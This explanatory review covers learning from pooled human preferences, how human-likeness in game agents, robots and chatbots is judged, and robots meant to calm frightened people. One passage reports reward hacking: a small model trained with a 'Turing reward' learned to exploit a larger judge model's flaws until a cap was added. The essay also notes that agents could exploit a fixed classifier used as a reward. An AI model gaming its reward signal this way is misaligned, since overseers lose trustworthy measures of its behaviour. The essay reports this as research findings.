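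Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising text and responding in short dialogues, with models of up to six billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says DPO is much simpler to implement and more stable to train. But DPO simplifies only the calculation: it still assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes how people choose, and it usually learns from a fixed collection of comparisons, the arrangement that went wrong in Pong.

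### When raters want different things

All these methods fit one reward to everyone's answers and infer how strong a preference is from how often people express it. Both assumptions can fail badly when the goal is comfort.

In an invented example, volunteers play the trapped person in a rehearsal and compare a robot that rests a soft arm on their shoulder with one that keeps its distance. Seventy percent mildly prefer being touched, and the other 30 percent are terrified by it. If everyone reports their preference accurately, touch wins 70 percent of the comparisons. The reward model then fits best when it gives touch a reward ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than keeping a distance, so a robot trained on this reward will touch everyone.

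If touch is worth +1 to each person in the majority and −10 to each person in the minority, its average value is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, and the robot should keep its distance. If the minority only slightly disliked touch, at −1, the average would be +0.4. Both situations produce the same comparisons, so the training data don't record the minority's terror. Lambert writes that modelling preferences at best compresses many dimensions into a single number, and here that number also combines the preferences of many people.

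Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) discuss a similar case in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A chatbot advises students on paying for college, and most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss for the students who need it. Siththaranjan et al. use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, including the rater's identity, mood and interpretation of the instructions.

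They also proved what the fitted reward represents. Given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. This has some odd consequences, which a slightly longer version of the example brings out. Suppose the robot can touch, talk, sit silently or shine its lamp in the person's eyes, and that people rank these as follows:

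| Share of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 70 percent | touch, talk, silence, lamp |
| 30 percent | talk, silence, lamp, touch |

Touch beats each of the three other options 70 percent of the time, for a total of 2.1. Talk beats touch 30 percent of the time and the other two always, for a total of 2.3, so the robot learns to talk. Without the lamp, which is nobody's first choice, touch scores 1.4 and talk 1.3, and the robot learns to touch. Which behaviours happen to be in the recordings can matter as much as what people think of them.

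Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by answering dishonestly, a known weakness of Borda count. With all four options present, the majority could make touch win again by pretending that talk was the worst option. Talk's score would fall to 0.9, and touch, still at 2.1, would narrowly beat silence at 2.0.

Pooling people's answers works well when they vary around the average by the same kind of random amount for every option, because the fitted reward then correctly ranks the options by average value. Ordinary carelessness produces roughly this kind of variation. Pooling causes problems when people agree about most options but are deeply divided about one, which seems quite likely with touch.

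### Whether choices reveal how much something matters

The second assumption can fail even with a single rater. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake in a reply with fixing dangerous medical advice. People would prefer the corrected reply almost every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also contain only one judgment for each pair, so they can't be used to measure how often people prefer one reply to the other.

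Researchers have proved that no method using only comparisons of replies to the same prompt can always find the best model among those it could produce. Suppose one model gives better medical answers and another gives better spelling. Two developers could agree on which reply to every prompt is better and still disagree on which model is better overall, because one cares more about medicine. Their comparisons would be the same, so any method would choose the same model for both and be wrong for one of them. Training often involves such trade-offs. In one DPO run, the total loss fell, but the loss rose on 27 percent of the prompts the researchers tracked.

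As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would pay for the better reply. This took only about 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing one. In a small test, training on these amounts picked the rater's preferred model 90 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for DPO. However, their theory covers only a single developer's preferences and doesn't settle how to weigh one person's terror against another's mild pleasure.

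### Learning a spread instead of a single number

Siththaranjan and colleagues address hidden context with *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each option a range of possible values instead of one number. One version uses a bell curve with a mean and a spread, and another assigns probabilities to fixed levels of value. An option that divides people should get a wide range, so the designers can see that it needs a closer look.

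They tested this on a public dataset in which raters had judged half of the chatbot replies for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They didn't tell the model which was which. In the bell-curve version, the replies themselves explained 89 percent of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent for the two combined. The drop shows that the method detected the raters' different standards.

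A designer can also train for the bottom of the range rather than the middle. The researchers tried this on prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply in 25 percent of cases. The better version of the bottom-of-the-range method did so in 13 percent, but was slightly less accurate in judging helpfulness. A rescue robot trained this way would probably avoid touching people, since touch would have a wide range.

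But this kind of caution does not recover the terror. The same paper proves that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which option has the highest average value. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) identifies another gap in the bell-curve version. If every mean and spread becomes ten times as large, the predicted preferences stay the same. In the touch example, a mean advantage of 0.52 with a combined spread of 1 predicts a 70 percent preference, and so does an advantage of 5.2 with a spread of 10.

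Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels per reply, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar for quality. They prove that these labels are enough to determine both the mean and the spread if the values follow a bell curve. They report better reward models and better policies on four datasets where raters disagreed. The labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges.

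The bell curve describes the touch example poorly, because people fall into two separate groups. Touch would also get the same label, "below the low bar", for someone who finds it slightly unpleasant and someone who panics. Designers could set the low bar at panic, but they would have to know in advance that panic was possible.

### Where these methods stood in 2025 and 2026

Learning from pooled comparisons was still the standard approach. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls RLHF the dominant way to align language models with human preferences, and says it in effect serves a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everyone's answers. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) says most methods still assume a single underlying reward and treat disagreement as noise.

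Gölz and colleagues worked out how much benefit people can lose this way. They assume that each person chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, and compare the average benefit people get from the trained policy with the highest achievable average. If each person answers only one question, every method must do badly in some cases. For people who pick the best option over the worst 99.3 percent of the time, their formula implies that any method can end up with as little as about 40 percent of the highest achievable average. RLHF and DPO can do far worse when training has to keep the policy close to the starting model.

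Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no permitted alternative would beat in a head-to-head vote. It has the best worst-case guarantee, but that does not make it better in every case. With only touch and distance to choose from, touch wins the vote 70 to 30, so Nash learning would also choose touch.

Other recent work tries to avoid averaging different people's preferences. *PrefMoE* (2026) trains several reward models and another network that combines them differently for each recording. *MixDPO* (2026) is a version of DPO that allows for preferences of different strengths. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one model can infer a new person's reward from a few of that person's comparisons.

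Kalra and colleagues train a separate policy for each new user. Their method turns every recording into a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected recording's list from the preferred one's. It then finds the few main directions in which these differences vary, which does not require a record of who gave which answer. A new user's answers to some comparisons determine how much each direction counts for that person, and reinforcement learning then produces a policy to match. They tested the method on simulated tasks such as highway driving, where speed, lane choice and avoiding collisions can conflict.

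This would suit a household robot that has weeks to get to know its owner. But a trapped child can't compare recordings, and a robot trying to help may have only one chance to find out whether the child wants to be touched. The designers could make the robot ask first, but they would then be writing a rule by hand again.

If one policy has to serve everyone, the obvious aim is to maximize the average benefit across types of people. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a result by Shirali and colleagues that finding such a policy may require knowing which type of person gave each answer. Datasets often omit this information, sometimes to protect the raters' privacy.

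## Can machines be trained to act human-like, and how is that judged?

People use "human-like" to mean at least three things. A game character could behave as people do, for instance by taking the same routes as human players. It could pass for a person, so that observers cannot tell whether a computer controls it. Or people could like it because it seems natural. A character can fit one of these definitions but not another. For example, human players sometimes leave the keyboard to answer the door, but observers may mistake the motionless character for a faulty program.

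Copying a person's movements does not guarantee that a robot will look human-like. In *ECHO-G* (2026), 45 people watched renderings of a humanoid robot gesturing along with speech and rated the gestures' human-likeness on a five-point scale. Gestures that a model generated from the sound and text of the speech scored 3.45, while a real person's gestures transferred to the robot's body scored 2.67. The transfer may have spoiled the movements, since a robot's joints differ from a person's.

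Doing what people do is the easiest of the three targets to write down. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) tests whether simulated people reproduce effects that psychologists and economists have measured. For example, people offer a stranger more money when the stranger can reject the offer than when the stranger must accept it. A fixed statistical procedure scores the results, so the test needs no raters. But it covers only behaviour that somebody has studied, and a program could reproduce every known effect and still fail to pass as human in conversation.

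### Raters watch a character walk

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) studied whether an agent could pass for a person. They used a commercial 3D combat game with the fighting switched off, so characters only had to reach one of 16 places on a large map. They recorded seven human players and two agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents earned reward for approaching and reaching the goal, and lost some for falling off the map or taking too long. The reward did not depend on style. The "symbolic" agent received only a few numbers, such as the direction and distance of the goal, while the "hybrid" agent also received a coarse depth image.

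Sixty raters each watched ten pairs of videos side by side and said which was more likely to be human. Six pairs compared a person with an agent, and four compared the two agents with each other. Raters correctly identified the person 84 percent of the time against the hybrid agent and 77 percent against the symbolic one. Both agents reached their goals reliably, so skill alone did not make them look human.

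When raters compared the two agents directly, most thought the hybrid agent looked more human than the symbolic one, even though it had been slightly easier to tell from a person. If human-likeness were a single quantity, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the more human-looking agent should have been harder to tell from a person. The two groups of raters saw different videos, so this mismatch may be chance. But the hybrid agent won 78 percent of these comparisons in one group and 62 percent in the other, and Devlin and colleagues suspect that raters' judgments depend partly on what else they have been watching.

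### Replacing the raters with a classifier

Collecting human judgements for every new version of an agent is slow and expensive, so the team also trained six classifiers to make the same judgements. The classifiers differed mainly in their input, which was the character's position over time, the video itself, a top-down picture of the route, or a "bar code" that squeezed each video frame into a single line. All six were trained on whether each recording actually came from a human or an agent, not on raters' opinions.

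The two classifiers that used only positions did best, identifying the source of 85 percent of new recordings. The classifier that used the picture of the route identified 58 percent. The majority of raters were right about every pair that included a person, so on those pairs the classifiers agreed with the majority as often as they were right. But when both videos showed agents, all six classifiers agreed poorly with the raters.

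This is a serious weakness in a training signal, because early in training every version of an agent is obviously a machine, and the signal has to show which version looks slightly more human. The best classifiers also used coordinates that raters never saw, so they probably reached the same answers as the raters for different reasons. Devlin and colleagues advise against using their classifiers as a reward, because an agent could learn to exploit a fixed classifier.

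### An agent that passed

Two years later, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, built an agent that passed a version of this test. They watched recordings of the two older agents and noticed three faults. The agents swung the camera wildly or turned suddenly, often ran into walls, and sometimes moved more slowly than expected. The team took the hybrid agent and added a penalty for each fault:

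- a penalty for changing the camera angle by more than a set amount in one step
- a penalty of 0.05 for hitting a wall
- a penalty of 0.01 for covering less than a set distance in one step

They also let the agent turn by six angles on each side instead of three. Then they trained it by ordinary reinforcement learning, without demonstrations or preference data.

Each of 192 crowd workers judged six pairs of videos. The typical rater picked out the person in five of six pairs against either older agent, but in only three of six against the new one, no better than guessing. Milani and colleagues counted an agent as passing if the 95 percent confidence interval for the raters' median accuracy included 50 percent, and only the new agent passed.

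Raters made many judgements of the new agent, but they all saw the same six pairs of videos, so the result depends on a few short recordings. They could replay the videos but could not step into the character's path to see how it reacted. The team also tested the penalties and the finer turning only together, so the penalties might not have been enough on their own.

Raters had to explain their choices, and the team sorted 395 of these explanations by reason. Raters most often mentioned smooth movement, followed by how the character responded to its surroundings and whether it seemed to have a purpose. Those who were usually right tended to see smooth movement as human, while the others more often saw it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected a computer to move more perfectly than a person.

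Raters also interpreted the question in different ways. It asked which video showed someone moving more like a human would in the real world. One rater objected that a real person would be badly hurt by such a jump, but another thought that bumping into a wall was what a distracted player would do. In a sample of 53 explanations, 11 were clearly about people playing games, two were clearly about people walking, and the other 40 could have been about either. An immersive game needs characters that look like people walking, but automated game testing needs agents that behave like players.

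### What the successful formula shows

The new agent is good evidence for the sceptical view that people have not tried hard enough to write these goals down. Its hand-written reward held up after full training, and nobody has yet tested a formula for comfort in this way. The claim that human-likeness is hard to write down seems wrong, or at least much too strong, for a short walk across a game map.

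However, the three penalties cover only the faults that people found by watching two particular agents, so they do not define human-likeness. An agent with a different fault, such as stopping briefly at every corner, might lose very little reward. Human judgement was still essential, but it came before and after training.

Milani and colleagues expect hand-written rewards to become much harder to use on complex tasks. Their example is building a house in the same style as its neighbours, where a designer would have to define what counts as a house and which features make up the style.

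Agents can also pass by learning from human demonstrations. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) restricts an agent to short sequences of actions learned from recordings of people. Its best agent often convinced raters that they were watching a human. In a follow-up with 22 raters, *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026), the strongest agents were nearly indistinguishable from people when turning a pen in a simulated hand. Raters often found no reliable clue on that task. An agent can therefore pass partly because people are bad at recognising human movement of that kind, in which case passing is weaker evidence that the agent moves like a human.

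### Minecraft tasks with no reward function

The house-building task comes from MineRL BASALT, a Minecraft competition that ran in 2021 and 2022. Its other tasks were to create a scenic waterfall, find a cave, and pen animals beside a village house. The organisers provided recordings of people doing each task but no reward function. Raters chose between pairs of videos, and a rating system similar to the one used in chess turned their choices into scores. Each score is relative to that year's other entries, so scores cannot be compared between years.

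The 2021 competition had a separate prize for the most human-like agent, because an agent can do a task well without seeming human. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that a team called KAIROS won both that prize and the main one. A script chose its agent's next action. The script used a classifier, trained on about 82,000 labelled images, to detect when the agent was looking at a cave, water or animals. A policy trained to imitate human players controlled the walking, and hand-written routines handled most of the rest.

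The second-placed team relied entirely on imitation. The third-placed team trained a reward model on comparisons between clips, but had no time to collect human judgements, so it labelled the comparisons by rule. A person's clip always ranked above an agent's, an agent's above random behaviour, and a later clip above an earlier one. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80 percent accuracy but did not visibly improve the agent, so the team left it out. None of the top teams used human feedback during training, although the rules allowed ten hours of it. The three scores were so close that the organisers thought a second round of judging might have changed the order.

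For 2022, the organisers renamed the contest to emphasise fine-tuning from human feedback, and gave every team a large model that OpenAI had trained to play Minecraft. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports the results, some of which are below.

| Entry | Main method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two expert players | – | 2.43 and 2.17 |
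| GoUp (first) | Scripts, image recognition and imitation | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | Copying actions from the most similar moment in a demonstration | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | Imitation with some hand-coded triggers | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | Imitation alone | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and a reward model trained on people's comparisons | −0.36 |
| Random agent | Random actions | −1.35 |

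Human feedback seems to have contributed little in either year. KAIROS, which had switched to learning from comparisons, scored slightly below the baseline that used only imitation. So did KABasalt, another team that tried to learn a reward model from preferences. This is weak evidence against the method, because each team could use at most four days of computing on one graphics processor and ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks. KABasalt also had to spend much of its effort getting incompatible software to work together.

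Scripts did best on house-building, the task that relied on them most. GoUp built its house from fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors, and scored 1.11, while no other team scored above 0.04. Much of house-building in Minecraft therefore seems laborious rather than hard to specify. But the two expert players scored about 2.3, so GoUp's scripts missed much of what raters wanted.

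The raters' detailed answers give some idea of where the agents fell short. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) released nearly 14,000 videos of people doing the tasks, along with the 3,049 comparisons from the 2022 judging. In each comparison, raters had also answered more specific questions, including which player seemed more human-like. GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as often as people did, but it was much worse at choosing a good location and taking a good picture. None of the agents studied in detail beat the human players on any question.

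### Where such tasks stand in 2026

Recent work on the same Minecraft tasks does not show whether agents have closed this gap. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) compares a new method with GoUp, UniTeam and KAIROS in the same game worlds, but it replaces the human raters with fixed criteria, citing fairness. An agent succeeds at the waterfall task if it empties its water bucket and ends with the waterfall in view. The original instructions were to make a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture, but the new criteria don't measure whether the waterfall is beautiful or the picture scenic. The dataset's creators had recommended human raters for all final evaluations.

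Feedback has worked better in games when it comes after demonstrations. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024) uses the usual steps for training a chatbot to train an agent in a commercial-style 3D game. The agent first learns to imitate human players, and preference data then steers it towards particular behaviour. Training the agent directly on preferences before reinforcement learning made the process much more efficient. Starting the reward model from the imitation agent's network also helped, presumably because that network could already interpret the screen.

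### Style of movement in robots

A robot can walk at the right speed in many styles, and a reward for speed does not distinguish between them. Jian, Wei and colleagues, in *LAPP* (2025), used preferences to teach style to a simulated four-legged robot, but the preferences came from a language model. The model read a description of the desired behaviour and numerical records of two stretches of movement, including the robot's speed, its height and which feet were touching the ground. It then said which stretch was better. A reward model learned to predict these answers, and the robot's total reward was:

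*r* = *βr*ₚ + *r*ₑ

Here *r*ₚ is the predicted preference, *r*ₑ is a hand-written reward for the task, and *β* sets the balance between them. The comparisons therefore added style to a hand-written reward that already covered walking. With instructions for quick steps, the robot took 4.54 steps per second, compared with 2.78 under the hand-written reward alone. With instructions for slow steps, it took 1.67. Under Eureka, a rival method in which a language model writes the reward function as code, it took 3.06 steps per second for quick steps and 2.38 for slow ones.

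The team also trained the robot to bound, so that its two front feet land together and then its two back feet. They measured success by averaging this quantity over time:

|*FL* − *FR*| + |*RL* − *RR*|

Each letter pair stands for one foot (front left, front right, rear left, rear right) and equals 1 when that foot is on the ground and 0 otherwise. A perfect bound scores zero. A designer who can write this formula could use it as a penalty in the reward, so bounding is not an opaque objective, and neither is the number of steps per second. The instructions could also ask for a "natural" gait, but these measurements do not show whether people would find the robot's movement natural.

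The robot also learned a full backflip, while training with the hand-written reward or Eureka reached a maximum rotation of only about 50 degrees on average. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had achieved the same flip by dividing it into five stages and writing a reward for each. Using a language model's preferences mainly saved that manual work, and a full training run cost about three dollars.

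### Passing for one particular person

Language models can learn to pass for a specific person. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a small model to write a person's next message after reading some of that person's earlier ones. They compared two rewards. One was for making the same points as the person's real reply, which rewards doing what the person did. The other was for passing as that person. A larger language model saw the real and generated replies and gave a score *s* from 1, if the real reply looked more like the person's, to 7, if the generated one did. The reward was:

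*r* = (min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6

The formula gives no extra reward for scores above 5. In early experiments without this limit, the small model learned to write replies that the larger model rated as substantially more human than the real ones. The team treated this as a sign that the small model was exploiting flaws in the larger model's ratings.

In the final test, 360 people saw a real reply and a generated one and tried to pick the real one. In conversations with chatbots, they picked the generated reply 57 percent of the time when the model had been trained to pass, and 50 percent when it had been trained to make the same points. For posts on the discussion site Reddit, the figures were 50 and 52 percent, too close to separate the two methods. A perfect imitation would score 50 percent. At 57 percent, people picked the generated reply slightly more often than the real one.

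Results on the two targets differed more clearly for OpenAI's GPT-5, which the team tested without extra training. Its Reddit replies covered many of the points that people had made, but they were so long and cautious that they read like an assistant's.

### Whether people want machines to seem human

Making machines act human-like is useful only if people want it, and the evidence that they do is mixed and mostly comes from small studies. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played a team game with three kinds of computer-controlled players. Nine chose the agent that combined a language model with reinforcement learning as the most human-like, and it also had the highest average rating for enjoyment. They liked that it seemed to adapt to the way they played, which a test based on watching videos would miss. However, no agent scored above neutral for human-likeness.

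In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), 21 people judged a robot that had learned handwriting from human examples. On a 5-point agreement scale, they averaged 3.76 when asked whether they preferred human-like behaviour, but only 3.24 when asked whether it made them trust the robot more. These answers are about human-like robots in general, and people may choose differently between two actual robots.

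For chatbots, there are far more data. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured how human the tone of a reply is by asking whether the words are more likely to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said". For a text *s*, the score is:

*T*(*s*) = ln [ (*P*("He said *s*") + *P*("She said *s*")) / *P*("It said *s*") ]

The measure uses probabilities from GPT-2, an early language model, to score how human-like a text's tone is. "Hello!" gets a positive score and computer code a negative one. The scores broadly agreed with the judgements of four annotators, so a computer can measure at least this aspect of human-likeness. However, a reply can have a very human tone without convincing anyone that a person wrote it.

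Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to five large collections of preference data, in which people had chosen between two replies to the same prompt. In all five, the preferred replies had a slightly less human tone on average, and were at most about 4 percent less likely to seem human. For greetings, people slightly preferred a more human tone, since few want a chatbot to open with a curt command.

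The data do not show that tone caused the preference, because the two replies usually came from different language models. In several of the published examples, the preferred reply came from a stronger model. People may have chosen better answers that happened to be less chatty. To test tone more directly, the researchers used DPO to train a model to sound less human, then asked people to compare its replies with the original model's on 500 prompts. People preferred the new model's reply for 40 percent of the prompts and the original's for 36 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

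The raters' comments are more informative than the totals. Some liked the original model because it was friendly and engaging. Others preferred the new one because it got to the point, so they were objecting to padding more than to human-likeness. But some did object to a chatbot pretending to be human, and one disliked it implying that it was sorry when it could not feel anything. Cheng and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to emotional support, where earlier research suggests that people prefer more empathetic language.

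## Can a robot calm frightened people, and who can tell?

An onlooker can judge from a video whether a game character moves like a person. Comfort is harder to judge because it depends on how somebody else feels. The most direct test with rescue robots is probably an experiment in *Non-facial and non-verbal affective expression in appearance-constrained robots* (2009), by Bethel, Bringes and Murphy. It tested whether people would find two robots more calming in an expressive mode than in the standard one. The robots, an iRobot Packbot Scout and an Inuktun Extreme-VGTV, were small tracked machines without human features.

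In the experiment, 128 participants met the robots in the dark inside a cramped, realistic mock-up of a disaster site. The team measured their reactions using participants' ratings of their own feelings, bodily signals, observations of behaviour, and structured interviews. Each method has a weakness. For example, people may give the answer they think the researchers want, and a racing heart can mean excitement as well as fear. A conclusion is therefore safer if several methods support it.

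People were calmer with the expressive robots. This supports the expressive mode as a whole, but a comparison between two modes cannot show which of its signals calmed people. The participants also knew they were not really trapped. A trapped child will probably meet a rescue robot only once, but the participants met more than one, and their reactions to later robots depended on the first. This matters if such people are to supply training data.

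### Rules for a robot without a face

People wrote the rules for the expressive behaviour, and the robots learned nothing from feedback. Bethel and Murphy (2008), in *Survey of Non-facial/Non-verbal Affective Expressions for Appearance-Constrained Robots*, reviewed work in psychology, computer science and robotics. They identified five ways for a faceless robot to express feeling, which were body movement, posture, orientation, colour and sound. They then ranked these methods for three distances from a person:

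- intimate, from contact to 0.46 metres
- personal, from 0.46 to 1.22 metres
- social, from 1.22 to 3.66 metres

Sounds, tones and music, for example, suit the two nearer zones, but background noise is likely to drown them out further away. A robot that examines an injured person has to pass through all three zones. For an earlier paper, *Non-facial/non-verbal methods of affective expression* (2007), Bethel and Murphy sent an Inuktun robot along a path around a victim and recorded what the victim would see at seven points along it. The views supported the rules, but didn't settle which motions are acceptable or how the surroundings change the impression a robot makes.

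Murphy later worked with Clifford Nass, who studied how people respond socially to technology, on a robot head called the Survivor Buddy. Murphy told Live Science, in *Behind The Scenes*, that people kept describing rescue robots as "creepy", and that even well-fed, well-rested volunteers reacted to them within an hour. The two researchers planned several remedies:

- **Movement:** the robot slows down when it is close to the person.
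- **Orientation:** the head keeps its gaze on the person.
- **Colour and light:** the robot is colourful and lit from behind, with dimmer headlights, because a black robot with bright lamps blinds people who cannot see it.
- **Sound:** the voice gets softer as the robot approaches.

These rules are sensible, and a program could check most of them, but they can fail in particular cases. A soft voice, for example, doesn't work when rescuers are drilling. Nass also pointed out that a robot is horrible if it rolls right up to a victim, but seems insincere if it declares its concern from a hundred feet away.

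The Survivor Buddy could also play music, a feature prompted by a mining accident in 2005, when the trapped miners asked for an MP3 player because they were tired of talking to the responders. Reviewing studies of posture and colour would not have uncovered this requirement, because it concerned boredom, which is easy to overlook when designing a robot for frightened people.

*Using Affect as a Communication Modality to Improve Human-Robot Communication* (Akgun, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey by Murphy and others of 28 doctors and therapists who had operated rescue robots to interact with victims. Murphy's group argued that rescue robots need social abilities to relieve victims until physical help arrives, and that social intelligence might make the robots less creepy. The survey collected informed opinions from operators, who see the robot differently from victims.

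### Expressions meant for rescuers

Akgun and colleagues knew of only one earlier attempt, by Bethel and Murphy, to give rescue robots expressive behaviour. Akgun's team ran three online studies because they wanted robots to use emotional displays to tell rescuers what was happening. They mentioned calmer victims only as a possible extra benefit. Their studies show how designers might choose a robot's expressions, and how poorly expressions chosen for one audience may suit another.

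The first study had 112 participants, and its analysis covers the 78 who passed attention and consistency checks. Participants read ten messages that a rescue robot might send and picked suitable expressions from a list of eleven. They tended to choose excitement or happiness for finding a survivor, fear for a risk of further collapse, and tiredness for a low battery. Rewording the messages made little difference.

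The second study replaced direct choices with a calculation. The team recruited 223 people and kept 133, who rated each message on how good, how powerful and how active it seemed. An existing survey had already rated emotion words on the same three scales, which run from −4.3 to 4.3. The calculation picks the emotion whose ratings are closest to those of the message. For "I found a victim that requires medical attention", the average ratings were 0.06, 1.42 and 1.88. Those for "surprised" are 1.42, 1.35 and 2.17, so the distance is:

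√[(0.06 − 1.42)² + (1.42 − 1.35)² + (1.88 − 2.17)²] = 1.39

This was the smallest distance to any emotion on the list. The second smallest, at 2.02, was to "angry". A robot that followed the calculation would therefore look surprised when it found an injured person, or angry if it could not look surprised. The calculation could not produce concern or sympathy because neither was on the list. The ratings also described the news itself, but a victim needs something other than the robot's reaction to the news.

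For the third study, the team recruited 151 people and analysed data from 102 of them. Participants played rescue workers, watching videos of a wheeled robot called Husky and trying to work out what it was reporting from text messages that the team had distorted to make them very hard to read. For 53 of the participants, Husky also displayed an emotion with coloured lights. The colour showed how good the emotion was, the brightness how powerful, and the speed of the pulses how active. Accuracy was about nine percentage points higher with the lights, but participants recognised each of the ten messages at most 60 percent of the time.

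Before the main task, all 102 participants had a training session on the five light patterns, and 41 failed to learn them all. Those who did learn them and then saw the lights could tell good news from bad more than 90 percent of the time. Participants' ratings of how helpful they found the lights did not predict how accurately they understood the robot, though with 53 people, the study could easily have missed a modest link. Still, people may like a signal that doesn't help them much, which is a reason for caution about training a robot's signals on people's opinions of them.

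A victim may also see a signal meant for rescuers. According to the first study, a robot that detects a risk of collapse should show fear, which is useful for an adult deciding whether to go in. On Husky, fear was a dim red light that pulsed slowly. A trapped child who had not learned the code would probably not recognise it as fear, but a robot with an expressive face or body could make the child more afraid.

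### Robots that breathe

Touch gives a robot another way to calm somebody. In *Design and Evaluation of a Touch-Centered Calming Interaction with a Social Robot*, Sefidgar, MacLean and colleagues tested a furry robot the size of a large cat, with a ribcage that moves as if it were breathing. Thirty-eight women held it on their laps and stroked it, once while it breathed and once while it was switched off. A sheet hid the robot and ear covers blocked its sound, so the women could only feel it. The team took seven measurements, and also took them beforehand while each woman sat alone.

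| Measure | Alone | Robot still | Robot breathing | Clear difference between still and breathing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhappy to happy (1–9) | 5.5 | 5.6 | 6.6 | Yes |
| Anxiety (6–24) | 9.8 | 10.4 | 9.2 | Yes |
| Breaths per minute | 15.8 | 18.6 | 18.1 | Yes |
| Heartbeats per minute | 72.3 | 75.1 | 73.8 | Yes |
| Calm to excited (1–9) | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | No |
| Feeling in control (1–9) | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6.0 | No |
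| Skin conductance (microsiemens) | 3.4 | 6.2 | 6.1 | No |

Sefidgar and colleagues conclude that the breathing robot relaxed people, and four of the seven measures support this. But heart rate was lower only in comparison with stroking a motionless robot. It was higher than when the women sat alone, because stroking takes some effort. On the scale from calm to excited, the average moved slightly towards excited, although the change was small enough to be chance. If the team had used only that scale, they would have found no sign that the robot calmed anyone.

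Heart rate would be hard to use as a reward because the effect was small and varied between people. The women's heart rate averaged 1.24 beats per minute lower with the breathing robot than with the still one, but the standard deviation of the difference was 2.31. If the differences followed a bell curve, about three in ten women had a faster heart rate with the breathing robot. Averaging over 30 people can reveal such an effect, but a robot with one child could not easily distinguish it from the change in heart rate when the child shifts a leg.

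Human feedback also played a large part in the design of the robot's breathing. The team started with a version at 15 breaths per minute that an earlier study had found to express relaxation. In pilot tests, a different rhythm at 20 breaths per minute seemed more relaxing, so they used that instead. This is learning from feedback in a loose sense, since the researchers did the learning. They needed very little data because they had only a few settings to choose between.

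The women, most of whom were fond of animals, started in a neutral mood, and Sefidgar and colleagues say further work must establish whether the effect occurs in someone intensely anxious. A later experiment came closer to real fear. Scientific American's *Humans 'catch' fear from robots that breathe like they're scared* reports that a team led by the psychologist Zachary Witkower gave more than 100 people a round, fluffy robot to hold during a frightening clip from the film *The Shining*. Some robots breathed steadily, some breathed fast as if afraid, and some did not move.

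Heart rates rose most in people who held the fast-breathing robots, and participants described these robots as afraid. People who held steadily breathing robots had slower heart rates, but the difference was not statistically significant. There is therefore stronger evidence that a breathing robot can make things worse for people who are already frightened than that it can help them.

Together, the two studies raise the possibility that training a robot on people's preferences could make it worse at calming them. Sefidgar and colleagues cite earlier work in which people sometimes expected the furry robot to mirror their own emotional state. If raters reward a robot for doing what they expect, it might learn to breathe quickly beside a frightened child because this seems sympathetic, and so make the child more afraid. Nobody has tested this, but a designer could check for it by measuring whether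 a behaviour calms people as well as whether raters like it.

### Children and the people who judge for them

Results from adults holding a robot in a laboratory may not apply to children, although the idea of calming robots comes partly from work with children. In the 1960s, the child psychiatrist Boris Levinson reported that young patients improved when his dog joined their therapy sessions. Sefidgar and colleagues also quote a therapist's account of a ten-year-old boy with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder who sat still and spoke gently to avoid frightening a gerbil crawling over his legs.

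The gerbil seems to have calmed the boy by giving him something to look after. Neither the rules for faceless robots nor the terms of the comfort formula would produce this behaviour. A rescue robot might help a child by saying that it is a little nervous of the dark and would like some company, but this could go badly with a child who needs to believe that somebody is in charge. The account is weak evidence, because the therapist chose the story, judged the result and had no similar child without a gerbil for comparison.

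Controlled trials in children's hospitals suit the question better. A child about to have an injection is frightened for a real reason, and researchers can randomly choose which children have a robot beside them. Several people can also judge the same few minutes. The child can choose from a row of drawn faces, a parent and a nurse can each rate the child's distress, and an observer can score a video, while a sensor can record heart rate.

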